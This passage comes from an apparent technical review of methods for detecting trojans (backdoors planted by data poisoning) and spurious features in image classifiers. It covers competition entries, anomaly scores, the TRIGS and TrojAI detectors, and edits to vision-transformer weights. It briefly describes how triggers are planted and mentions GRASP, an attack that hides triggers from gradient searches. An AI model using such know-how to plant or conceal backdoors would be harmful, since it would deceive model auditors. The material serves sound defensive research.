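1. RFLA-Gen2, by a team at UNIST, a South Korean university
2. FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University
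3. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford
4. Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, lists FEUD's score on each trojan. These scores average 45%, so RFLA-Gen2 was the only entry to beat 49%.

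These scores are hard to interpret because the entrants knew all twelve triggers in advance. They could adjust a method until a fork appeared in its images for "cicada", which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. UNIST attributes its team's success partly to carefully adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The best settings for these twelve trojans may not be the best for others.

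A second challenge avoided this problem. The network also contained four natural feature trojans whose triggers only the organizers knew. Entrants could use any means to find these triggers but submit only one guess for each.

### Prototype Generation

Maximizing a class's score tends to produce the class's ordinary features instead of the trigger, and each entry addressed this differently. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) was originally a method for making natural-looking examples of a class. It first adjusts a random image until the network assigns all classes about equal probability. It then changes the image's pixels directly to raise one class's logit, using the usual speckle penalty and small random changes to the image.

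They wanted the network to process the generated images much as it processes photographs. To test this, they made images for 11 ImageNet classes and compared the activations with those for 100 photographs of each class. In 55 of the 67 layers of a ResNet-18, the generated images were closer to the class average than the photographs typically were.

This is useful for depicting a class, but, as with VITAL, an image that closely matches ordinary photographs of cicadas will probably not show a fork.

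For the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow added a diversity term, which favors sets of images that show different features of the class, in the hope that some would show the trigger. They also replaced logit maximization with cosine similarity, because they had found that maximizing the logit "tended to obscure subtler features (such as trojans)".

Casper and colleagues don't specify which vectors the new objective compares. If it compares the network's 1,000 logits z with a vector that is 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, it equals

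z_target / √(Σ_k z_k²)

This number depends on how large the target logit is relative to the others and cannot exceed 1. Once an image resembles a cicada, adding more cicada features therefore raises the number only slightly, which gives the diversity term more influence.

The class's ordinary features still dominated many of the images. Tagade and Rumbelow think finding trojans reliably would require larger batches of images and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make the method hard to use at scale. They had kept the constraints on the image weak to avoid pictures that look sensible but do not reflect what the network has learned. The organizers had predicted in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that strong constraints would help, since people can easily recognize the triggers. The method's last-place finish fits that prediction, but the entries differed in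 too many ways to isolate the cause.

### FEUD

FEUD turns a rough adversarial patch into a realistic picture. In the code repository, Moore and Shriver divide the method into three stages:

1. **Estimate the trigger.** The program optimizes a patch on photographs, much as the adversarial patch method does. It penalizes speckle, low contrast and resemblance to the target class, for which the user supplies five clear photographs of that class.
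2. **Describe it.** A captioning tool based on CLIP writes a description of the patch.
3. **Redraw it.** A diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually removing noise, redraws the patch with the caption as a guide.

The table compares the discovery rates (in percent) that Reese and colleagues reported for FEUD with those of the adversarial patch in the original benchmark. It also shows what FEUD's captions described.

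| Trigger | Target class | Content of FEUD's caption | FEUD | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | Yellow object with a face | 82 | 26 |
| Clownfish | Albatross | Clownfish in water | 92 | 54 |
| Green star | Orangutan | Green star | 45 | 63 |
| Strawberry | Goose | Bitten piece of fruit | 17 | 49 |
| Jaguar | Vizsla (a dog breed) | Dog on grass with a toy | 13 | 22 |
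| Elephant skin | Ice cream | Plate of food with bananas | 5 | 3 |
| Jellybeans | Ruler | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27 | 33 |
| Wood grain | Capuchin (a monkey) | Birds on a branch | 5 | 14 |
| Fork | Cicada | Fork on a plate | 85 | 90 |
| Apple | Bucket | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3 | 1 |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | Hamburger | 88 | 3 |
| Donut | Spoonbill (a wading bird) | Donuts in a bag | 76 | 6 |
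| Mean | | | 45 | 30 |

Most of FEUD's advantage comes from the sandwich, the donut and the emoji. Reese and colleagues report no scores for the patches before captioning and redrawing, so it is unclear how much these stages helped. The penalty for resembling the target class may also have contributed.

Some of the captions revealed the trigger. The caption for the fork trojan was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". The caption for the green star was also correct, but only 45% of participants picked the star. They may have seen only the images, since they would probably have done better if they had read the caption.

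For the jaguar trojan, the caption was "there is a dog that is standing in the grass with a toy". The target class is a dog breed, so the patch evidently resembled the target class despite the penalty. The diffusion model then turned it into a more realistic dog. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition, but the diffusion model makes wrong guesses look realistic too.

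The diffusion model also redraws the patch without using the classifier, so it can add details that the classifier doesn't respond to or remove ones that it does. An auditor would still need to check the result with a copy/paste attack. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver called the method "still very experimental".

FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, but it did about as well on natural features, averaging 63% compared with 59% for patches. It averaged 12.5% on styles, the same as random guessing.

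### RFLA-Gen2

The winning entry modified the original benchmark's fine-tuned generator, which had averaged 42%. The UNIST team changed both the generator's training and the choice of images.

The training loss penalizes patches that resemble the target class. The team also trained the generator several times and chose the best patches from all the runs, which should help if one run settles on the wrong feature.

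To choose patches, the team measured how confidently the trojaned network assigned a patched photograph to the target class. For natural feature trojans, they also compared the trojaned network with a reference model, a network of the same kind believed to be free of the trojan. They reasoned that a trojan can affect classes that look like the trigger. For example, a network trained to label spoons "lawn mower" might label ladles that way too.

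The team therefore looked for classes that the trojaned network confused with the target class, and checked whether the network labeled the generated patch as one of them. If it confused ladles with lawn mowers, for example, a patch it labeled "ladle" would be a promising candidate for the lawn mower trojan. The reference model helps exclude ordinary confusions. If a clean network also mistakes tractors for lawn mowers, that mistake is not evidence of a trojan.

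Casper and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed. The comparison with a clean network is the hardest for an auditor to copy, because one who receives only the suspect network may not have a suitable clean network.

### TextCAVs

TextCAVs ranks words by how strongly the concepts they describe should raise a class's logit. It doesn't synthesize images, so it is an alternative to feature synthesis.

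The name *TextCAVs* comes from concept activation vectors, or CAVs. A CAV is a direction in a network's activation space that represents a concept such as "striped". Earlier methods needed a set of example photographs to find each direction. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) needs only the word for the concept, because it uses CLIP to represent that word.

CLIP and the classifier represent images with different lists of numbers, so Nicolson and colleagues train a linear map h from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's penultimate activations, and another map g in the opposite direction. For a photograph with CLIP embedding c and classifier activations a, training minimizes

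‖h(c) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − c‖²

An image classifier has no activations for text, so this loss covers only photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add terms that penalize any change when an embedding goes through both maps and back. For a text embedding t, the term is

‖g(h(t)) − t‖

This discourages h from losing information about the text, but it doesn't guarantee that h maps the word "fork" to the activations that photographs of forks produce.

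After training, the vector for a concept is v = h(t). The method then computes the directional derivative, which measures how quickly the target logit rises when the activations move a little in the direction v. In a ResNet-50, the logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so the derivative is simply

w · v

where w is the list of weights that connect the penultimate layer to the target class. The calculation needs no image, and testing another word takes almost no time.

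The highest-ranked words usually describe the class itself. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the top words for "bullfrog" were mostly names of frogs, toads and turtles, and those for "cellphone" included "mp3 player" and "phone case". A trigger could easily go unnoticed in such a list. To find it, an expert can ignore the expected words and test others as they come to mind.

Nicolson automated the step for the competition by using a reference model, as the UNIST team did. He asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class and calculated how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each word than an ordinary pretrained network. He then submitted the five words with the largest difference for each target class. Words such as "toad" should show little difference, because both networks respond to them.

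This comparison was probably easier than most because the trojaned network was a briefly fine-tuned version of a pretrained ResNet-50. Two separately trained networks would differ in many other ways.

TextCAVs can also miss a trigger because the word for it is not on the list, or because h represents it badly. Nicolson and colleagues fit h on ordinary photographs, which often contain forks and chairs but rarely a pasted emoji or a dog repainted in wood grain. This may help explain why TextCAVs finished third on the twelve known trojans but found all four secret ones, whose triggers were natural features.

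### The four secret trojans

The table shows every guess. Five entries took part, because this challenge also accepted existing methods such as SNAFUE.

| | Trojan 1 | Trojan 2 | Trojan 3 | Trojan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Target class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
| Success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
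| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The guesses in italics were wrong. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four triggers, FEUD and Prototype Generation three each, and SNAFUE one. The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct. Both are ImageNet classes, so the search for confused classes may have guided the UNIST team's guesses.

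These results are better evidence than the survey scores because nobody could tune a method to reveal a trigger they didn't know. There was also no list of answers to choose from, so a random guess would almost never be right. Of the 20 guesses, 15 were correct. Four of the five entrants identified the chair, even though that trojan works on only 17.6% of images, the lowest success rate of all sixteen trojans.

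Prototype Generation came last in the survey but did much better in the competition. Survey participants saw ten images and had to pick an answer, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow could generate more images and use what they knew about the method. The tool may therefore be more useful to experts than to the public.

SNAFUE, by contrast, did worse in the competition than in the original survey. Survey participants picked the right natural feature from its photographs 77% of the time, but the entrant who used it named only one of the four secret triggers. With one user and four trojans, this may be partly bad luck. But the survey's multiple-choice format also made the task easier. Boxing gloves are a sensible guess for "punching bag", and a network may really associate the two, but a survey participant could have made that mistake only if boxing gloves were among the eight answers.

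Entrants still knew more than an auditor would. They knew the four target classes and that each had exactly one secret trigger, an everyday object. They also had the network, so they could test a guess before submitting it by pasting the object into photographs.

Entrants might even have found the triggers without any interpretability tool. In the benchmark, a detector found each natural feature trigger in about one in 1,500 training photographs. At that rate, about 33 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would contain a chair, and the network would label about six of them "coho salmon". Anyone who looked through the photographs with that label might have noticed the chairs among the fish. Casper and colleagues don't describe any entrant doing this, and the competition had no such baseline to show how much the tools helped. The approach would not work for the patch and style trojans,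 since ordinary photographs hardly ever contain their triggers.

### After the competition

Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now discover patch and natural feature trojans, while style trojans "remain elusive". No method published since then seems to have been scored on this benchmark. *DISTIL* (2025) takes a related approach to FEUD's, but its diffusion model starts from pure noise and uses the classifier's gradients at each step to steer the image towards a trigger. This avoids redrawing a finished patch without reference to the classifier, but it is not yet known whether people would recognize more triggers in the results.

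Nicolson and colleagues have since tested TextCAVs on a planted bias in medical images. They trained one ResNet-50 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They trained a second network on the same data after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining training image with a collapsed lung also showed a device, so the network could rely on the device as a spurious sign of a collapsed lung.

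They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. For collapsed lungs, the biased network's AUC was 0.68 on the ordinary test set, and the standard network's was 0.73. On a test set with the same bias as the training data, the biased network's AUC rose to 0.81, so a hospital that collected its test images the same way as the training images could have mistaken it for a good network.

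Nicolson and colleagues used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from the reports by how strongly they should raise each network's score for a collapsed lung. Of the top 50 sentences for the biased network, 44 mentioned support devices and two related to collapsed lungs. For the standard network, 13 mentioned devices and 28 related to collapsed lungs.

A count of 44 out of 50 would probably alarm an auditor even without a second network for comparison. The standard network's 13 are harder to judge. They could reflect a milder version of the same bias, since nobody had removed the ordinary association between devices and illness. They could also be errors, since both the map h and the gradients may add noise, as Nicolson and colleagues note.

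## Telling a flawed model from a normal one by its visualizations

A synthesized image can reveal a flaw only if the flaw changes the image. Researchers can therefore test a visualization method without survey participants by measuring whether flawed networks produce different images from normal ones. Detecting a difference is easier than identifying a trojan's trigger, because a trojaned network's images can look unusual without showing what the trigger is.

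Denain and Steinhardt ran such a test on 36 ResNet-50 networks. Twelve were normal reference models, trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. The other 24 each had a flaw.

### Caricatures and the anomaly score

The feature synthesis method in this test is the caricature. It starts from a photograph x and shows what a whole layer responds to in it, instead of what activates one neuron, channel or class. The search looks for a new image x′ that maximizes

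f(x′) · f(x)

where f lists all the activations of the chosen layer. Channels that respond strongly to the photograph count most, so the new image exaggerates whatever the layer picked up. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures of 50 photographs for seven layers of each network.

They compared caricatures with four attribution methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a fixed baseline image to the photograph. Guided Backpropagation uses the ordinary gradient but drops negative values as it passes back through the network. Grad-CAM marks the broad regions where the last convolutional layer supports the output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

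Even two normal networks produce somewhat different visualizations, and the anomaly score allows for this. Let z be the suspect network's visualization of a photograph, and let z_1 to z_12 be those of the reference models. Then

anomaly score = (average of d(z, z_i) over the references) / (average of d(z_i, z_j) over pairs of references)

The distance d is LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they cause in another network and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. If the references are 0.40 apart on average and the suspect is 0.50 away from them, the score is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25.

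A method detects a flawed network if the network's average score over the 50 photographs is higher than every reference model's. A thirteenth normal network would have about a one in 13 chance of scoring highest, so a single detection is weak evidence.

### Which flaws changed the visualizations

The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Flaw | Networks | Caricatures | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
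|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on stylized images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to fool the network. Denain and Steinhardt call the first three kinds of flaw stark. Every method detected at least nine of the ten networks with these flaws, but most of those networks also had clearly lower validation accuracy, so an auditor would hardly need visualizations to notice a problem. Other research groups had trained these networks, some with different batch sizes or fewer passes over the data, so the methods may have partly detected differences in training rather than the flaws.

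The other 14 networks have subtler flaws. Caricatures did best on these but detected only seven, including all six backdoored networks. Each of the seven layers alone detected between zero and five of the six backdoors, so averaging over layers probably reduced random variation.

Surprisingly, caricatures detected the backdoors even though the 50 photographs did not contain the triggers. The heavy poisoning may explain this. Half of the backdoored networks had the trigger and a false label on 30% to 50% of their training images. A network trained on so many fewer correctly labelled photographs may well develop different features, whatever the trigger is. Casper and colleagues poisoned only about a thousandth as much of the training data for each of their patch trojans, which should leave much weaker traces.

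Four networks were trained with a spurious cue, the class number printed on 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. Caricatures detected only one of these networks, probably the 100% one, since only its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell substantially. Integrated Gradients detected all four but only one of the six backdoored networks. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect would have no way to choose between the two methods.

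None of the methods detected the networks trained without the backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel class. Denain and Steinhardt conclude that removing a class has little effect on the features a network learns, probably because classes share most of them. But these networks misclassify every image of the missing class, so calculating the accuracy for each class would expose the flaw.

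### Finding the images that a flaw affects

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score is highest on the images that a flaw affects. For each network with a subtle flaw, they compared 40 ordinary photographs with 40 affected ones, such as photographs containing a backdoor's trigger. They used AUC to measure how well the score separated the two groups. With so few images, an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance. Across all methods, layers and networks, 54% of the AUCs fell in that range and only 31% exceeded 0.7.

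The attribution methods did very well on backdoors, with AUCs of 0.94 or more. But each map explains the class its network outputs. On an image with the trigger, the backdoored network usually outputs the target class and the reference networks output the correct one, so the maps explain different classes. Comparing the networks' predicted classes would have identified much the same images.

Most caricatures scored close to chance, but those from the deepest of the seven layers had AUCs from 0.69 to 0.93 on the six backdoors. With ordinary photographs, this layer had detected none of the six backdoored networks. Both results make sense if the layer represents the trigger strongly only when it is in the picture. An auditor without the trigger would then see nothing unusual in that layer's caricatures.

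Caricatures rarely helped with the spurious cue either. Of 28 combinations of layer and network, only one had an AUC above 0.7. For the missing classes, two of the 33 AUCs were above 0.7, both from attribution methods.

Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. The reference models differ only in their random seeds, while real networks also differ in architecture and training settings, which would make a small anomaly harder to notice. The heavy poisoning made some backdoors conspicuous, and in the second test the affected images were already in the set, whereas a real auditor has to guess which images to try. A method that passes may therefore still not work in an audit, but failing is strong evidence that it isn't sensitive enough to the flaw.

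However, the detection score averages over whole images and over 50 photographs, so it could miss a small detail that a person would notice, such as a fork in the corner of one caricature.

### A detector trained on optimized images

Caricatures need a starting photograph, and a fixed distance measure may miss important differences. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) avoids both problems by starting from random noise and training a network to do the comparison.

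For each class i, their method optimizes two images. One minimizes the class's logit z_i and the other maximizes it:

- minimize z_i(x) + penalties
- minimize −z_i(x) + penalties

The penalties discourage large pixel values and speckle. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so this produces 2,000 images, which together form the network's signature. The researchers collect signatures from many networks known to be clean or trojaned, and train a detector to tell the two apart.

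Minimizing a logit can help because a universal trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. Adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the logit of any class except the target, so traces of the trigger could appear in the images for hundreds of classes. In one set of small networks, the triggers were in the corners of the training images, and traces of them are visible in the corners of the images that minimize a logit.

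Because 2,000 images are a lot of input for a detector, Hussein and colleagues also tried a compressed signature. For each pixel position, they computed 11 statistics, including the mean, the extremes and the quartiles, separately for the minimized images, the maximized images and all the images together. This gives 33 numbers per position, however many classes there are.

For the ImageNet test, Hussein and colleagues fine-tuned 1,200 vision transformers, half of them with a trojan. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, treats them as a sequence, and exchanges information between them at each layer. Every trojan had a random target class and its own trigger, a 32 × 32 pixel patch of blurry random colours that appeared in 1% of the training images. The trojaned networks were about as accurate as the others on clean images (78% to 79%), but their accuracy fell to almost zero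 when the trigger was present. The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 of the networks and tested it on the other 200.

The table gives the AUC for telling trojaned networks from clean ones, in this dataset and in two existing collections of smaller convolutional networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGS, maximized images | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, minimized images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
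| TRIGS, both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, compressed signature | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

MM-BD looks for a class whose logit can exceed the others by an unusually large margin. K-Arm reconstructs triggers, focusing on the classes that look most promising. Both performed close to chance on the ImageNet transformers.

Ordinary class visualization produces maximized images, and the TRIGS version that used only these had the lowest AUC of the four versions on every dataset. On ImageNet, the gap between maximized and minimized images could be due to chance, because the detector's results varied a good deal between training runs, but on CIFAR-10 the gap is far too large to be chance. The class visualizations in the ImageNet benchmark's human surveys all maximized logits, so it is unknown whether people would recognize more triggers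 in minimized images.

With both kinds of image, TRIGS classified 87% of the ImageNet networks correctly. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms where trojans are rare. If one network in 100 had a trojan and the detector was right 87% of the time on both trojaned and clean networks, only about one in 16 flagged networks would be trojaned.

The detector also needs many example networks. In tests on Tiny ImageNet, using 250 instead of 1,000 made little difference, but 100 were too few. Hussein and colleagues also trained the example networks on a small share of the data, to imitate a defender with few images. About 6% of the dataset was enough when these networks had the same architecture as the suspects. With a different architecture, the AUC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9.

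All the ImageNet networks began from the same pretrained weights and had the same kind of trigger, a patch of random colour, so the result may not carry over to trojans triggered by a style or a fork. Hussein and colleagues also didn't test whether people could recognize a trigger in the signature, and these triggers depicted nothing people could name.

### Trigger reconstruction and weight analysis

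TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, tested detectors on a much wider range of networks. Teams submitted programs, which the organizers ran on clean and trojaned networks hidden from the teams. Two approaches dominated.

Neural Cleanse and TABOR use trigger reconstruction. Another method, weight analysis, doesn't require running the network on any image. It summarizes the weights, for example by their averages and extremes in each layer, and trains a classifier on the summaries from networks known to be clean or trojaned.

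Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful approach, especially as networks grew larger. Weight analysis is much faster and works best on smaller networks, if there are reference models to learn from. Results from individual rounds are more mixed. In a 2022 round with image classifiers, a simple linear classifier of weights had an AUC of 0.99, while the trigger reconstruction entry in the report had 0.86. In a 2023 round with object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image, trigger reconstruction had an AUC of 0.93, while the same linear classifier had 0.52.

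Weight analysis can also work on object detectors, as the linear classifier scored 0.96 in an earlier round with one dataset and two architectures. The 2023 round had more varied datasets and architectures, which probably made weights harder to compare. Weight analysis also works much better when networks start from the same pretrained weights, because the classifier can then compare them weight by weight. Networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features in different neurons. For vision transformers trained from random weights on traffic signs, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.44. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them raised it to 0.90. In the round with image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC for transformers from 0.98 to 0.81 because it discarded useful information about position.

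One form of weight analysis needs no other network. In a network such as ResNet-50, whose penultimate activations cannot be negative, a universal trojan tends to give the target class an unusually large sum of final-layer weights, because the network has to choose that class for any kind of image containing the trigger. A statistical test can check whether one class's sum is an outlier. But normal variation differs between architectures and datasets, so setting a good threshold still requires known examples.

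The bigger difference for an auditor is that weight analysis gives a probability that the network has a trojan, while trigger reconstruction gives a candidate trigger, which the auditor can paste into photographs to see how the network responds. Reconstruction takes far more computation, though, and usually assumes a small trigger that looks the same in every image.

Clean networks can also respond to small patterns that nobody planted, which causes false alarms. Ex-Ray, a method from the programme, tries to filter these out by comparing the neurons that a reconstructed trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as a natural feature. This improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

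Detectors from one round often did poorly on another. The team that developed K-Arm had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the programme's first four image classification rounds, but K-Arm scored 0.51 on the transformers that Hussein and colleagues trained. Attackers can also make a trigger harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how the network responds around images with the trigger, so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger.

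### A trojan as a direction inside a vision transformer

When the trigger is known, a trojan is fairly easy to locate inside a vision transformer. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. At each layer, they calculated the average change in activations that the trigger causes:

r = average over x of (activations for x with the trigger − activations for x)

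The result, r, is a direction in the network's activation space. To test whether this direction causes the trojan's behaviour, r was added to the activations of clean images. On average, the networks then assigned 94% of these images to the target class. Subtracting r from the activations of images with the trigger raised accuracy from 2% to 54%.

They then removed the direction from the network permanently. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1, taken from the layer where adding and subtracting it began to have the most effect. Each weight matrix W that writes to the shared activations becomes

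W_new = W − r̂ · r̂ᵀ · W

After this change, the matrix's output has no component along r̂. Across 33 networks, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit failed only on CIFAR-100, for a trojan that blends a fixed picture into the whole image.

Such a direction may not match any single neuron, which fits Casper and colleagues' explanation of why images of individual neurons can miss a trigger. An image optimized to move the activations along r might show the trigger more clearly, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not make any. An auditor would already need the trigger to calculate r this way, and the researchers leave finding r without it to future work.

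They did test whether gradient searches use the direction r. They altered clean CIFAR-100 images, with changes too small to see, until the network mislabelled them. For two trojans with nearly invisible triggers, one that warps the image and one that reduces its range of colours, the changes that led to the target class tended to move the middle layers' activations along r. The changes did not do this for a trojan triggered by a visible patch, presumably because they were too small to draw the patch.

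The type of trigger also affects where the network processes it. A vision transformer collects information from the whole image in an extra element, the class token, which it uses to classify the image. Nearly invisible triggers reached this token in earlier layers than fixed patches did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can recognize a faint distortion in each square of the image separately, but needs to combine information about position to recognize a patch.

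They used this difference to build a detector that needs neither images nor the trigger. It checks whether the early layers' weights are unusually well aligned with the final layer's weights for one class. The check takes about a minute per network and easily detected the warping and colour trojans, but it failed completely on patches. In tests by Wang and colleagues, TABOR detected patch trojans but not warping. Those tests used small convolutional networks, so nobody yet knows how well the two methods would work together on one set of models. An attacker who controls the training could also avoid the weight check fairly easily.

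## Finding spurious features that ordinary training produced

Researchers don't know in advance which spurious features a network learned in ordinary training, as they do with trojans they planted, so they have to verify each suspected feature separately. They usually show the network images that contain the feature but not the object, or change the feature in an image and see whether the output changes.

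### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found several such features in GoogLeNet by visualizing whole layers. They ran a million ImageNet training images through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each image. They arranged these million lists of numbers on a plane, with similar lists close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualization to make a small picture for each average.

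To connect the pictures with classes, they estimated how much a cell's activations h contribute to the logit z_k of class k:

contribution = h · (gradient of z_k with respect to h)

This is exact where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the last layer before the output, and approximate in earlier layers.

Plotting the difference between the contributions to two similar classes shows what the network uses to tell them apart. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues therefore pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

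The researchers tried ten patches suggested by comparisons of this kind on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the predicted wrong label in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also pasted in random noise to check that the patches weren't working just by covering the original animal or object.

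An atlas shows only activations that the sampled images cause, and averaging within a cell can hide rare activations. Carter and colleagues tested a single network and warned that many comparisons yield no working patch. They expected a systematic search to need a different method.

### SNAFUE across all 1,000 classes

SNAFUE makes such a search possible by looking for photographs that a classifier represents similarly to successful synthetic patches. Casper and colleagues first tried it on the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three of them from the activation atlases. On a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, SNAFUE found photographs that worked for all nine attacks. In most cases the photographs showed features similar to those the earlier researchers had noticed, and some showed new ones. Since the atlases came from GoogLeNet, at least some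 of these associations are probably not specific to one network.

The large search used each ImageNet class as the source and the five classes the network most often confused with it as targets. That made 5,000 attacks, with ten photographs chosen for each. A photograph counted as successful if pasting it into images of the source class raised the share the network labelled as the target class by at least 50 percentage points. Of the 50,000 photographs, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded.

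SNAFUE's photographs succeeded about two thirds as often as the control patches, which succeeded only 10.4% of the time. Casper and colleagues cut the control patches from the centre of photographs of the target class itself and selected them just as strictly. Even a picture of the target class therefore seldom overrides the rest of the image.

However, the 3,451 successes are individual photographs, and ten photographs of cats may all reveal the same flaw. Some may reveal no flaw, because the source and target classes were already similar and SNAFUE's filter sometimes lets through photographs that resemble the target. Casper and colleagues report hundreds of easily described vulnerabilities but do not say for how many of the 5,000 attacks people agreed on a description. They also seem to have selected and scored the photographs on the same 50 validation images per class, which would inflate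 both percentages.

Photographs almost never worked as attacks between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "traffic light", because vehicles' vision systems can fail to detect pedestrians. Only one of the 1,000 photographs succeeded by the same standard, although the synthetic patches for these pairs usually fooled the network on more than half of the images. Either SNAFUE missed photographs that would have worked or, more worryingly for anyone interpreting synthetic patches, none existed. A synthetic patch that makes a network label a coat as a fire engine is poor evidence that any ordinary object would do so.

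### Biased data or confused representations

Casper and colleagues attribute some of the failures to dataset bias. Adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope made the network label it "carton", and adding a young child to a bicycle built for two made it "tricycle". Cats sit in cartons and children ride tricycles, so the network probably learned these associations from photographs of them together.

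Other failures are harder to explain that way. The network treated black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues presume that these pairs share features inside the network. The baseball and the shark's mouth look like another such pair. But the noodles that pushed GoogLeNet's classification of a frying pan towards "wok" look like a case of dataset bias. Carter and colleagues suspect that ImageNet has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

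The distinction matters for repairs. Adding photographs of woks without noodles might fix the wok class, but the shark photographs presumably contain hardly any baseballs to remove. Neither group reports counting how often the suspected features appear in the target class's training images, which would be a fairly direct way to tell the two explanations apart.

### Fewer features to inspect

Copy/paste attacks reveal confusions between pairs of classes. Another approach is to ask people whether each of the features that contribute most to a class belongs to the object. People check only these features because a ResNet-50's penultimate layer has far too many to inspect for every class.

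Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number by refitting the final layer. They kept the rest of the network and chose new weights w that minimize

prediction error + λ · [ ((1 − α) / 2) · Σ w_i² + α · Σ |w_i| ]

where α, between 0 and 1, balances the two penalties. The penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. With 20 to 30 features per class, a network can still be nearly as accurate as before. In the standard ResNet-50 they studied, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, the sparse version still reached 69.8%, while the original fell to 58.5%. Looking at a few features is thus much less misleading with the sparse network.

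Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use these features. They showed crowd workers synthesized images for five features, along with the features' weights, but did not name the class. The workers then chose which of three photographs they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing. The study used an adversarially trained network because synthesized images from standard networks are often hard to interpret.

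Synthesized images also helped people understand mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse network's errors on ImageNet, setting one feature to zero corrected the label. Workers who saw the misclassified photograph and a synthesized image of the problematic feature said the photograph contained the pattern in 71% of cases, against 17% for a randomly chosen feature. One such pattern was red tips, which the network associated with maracas.

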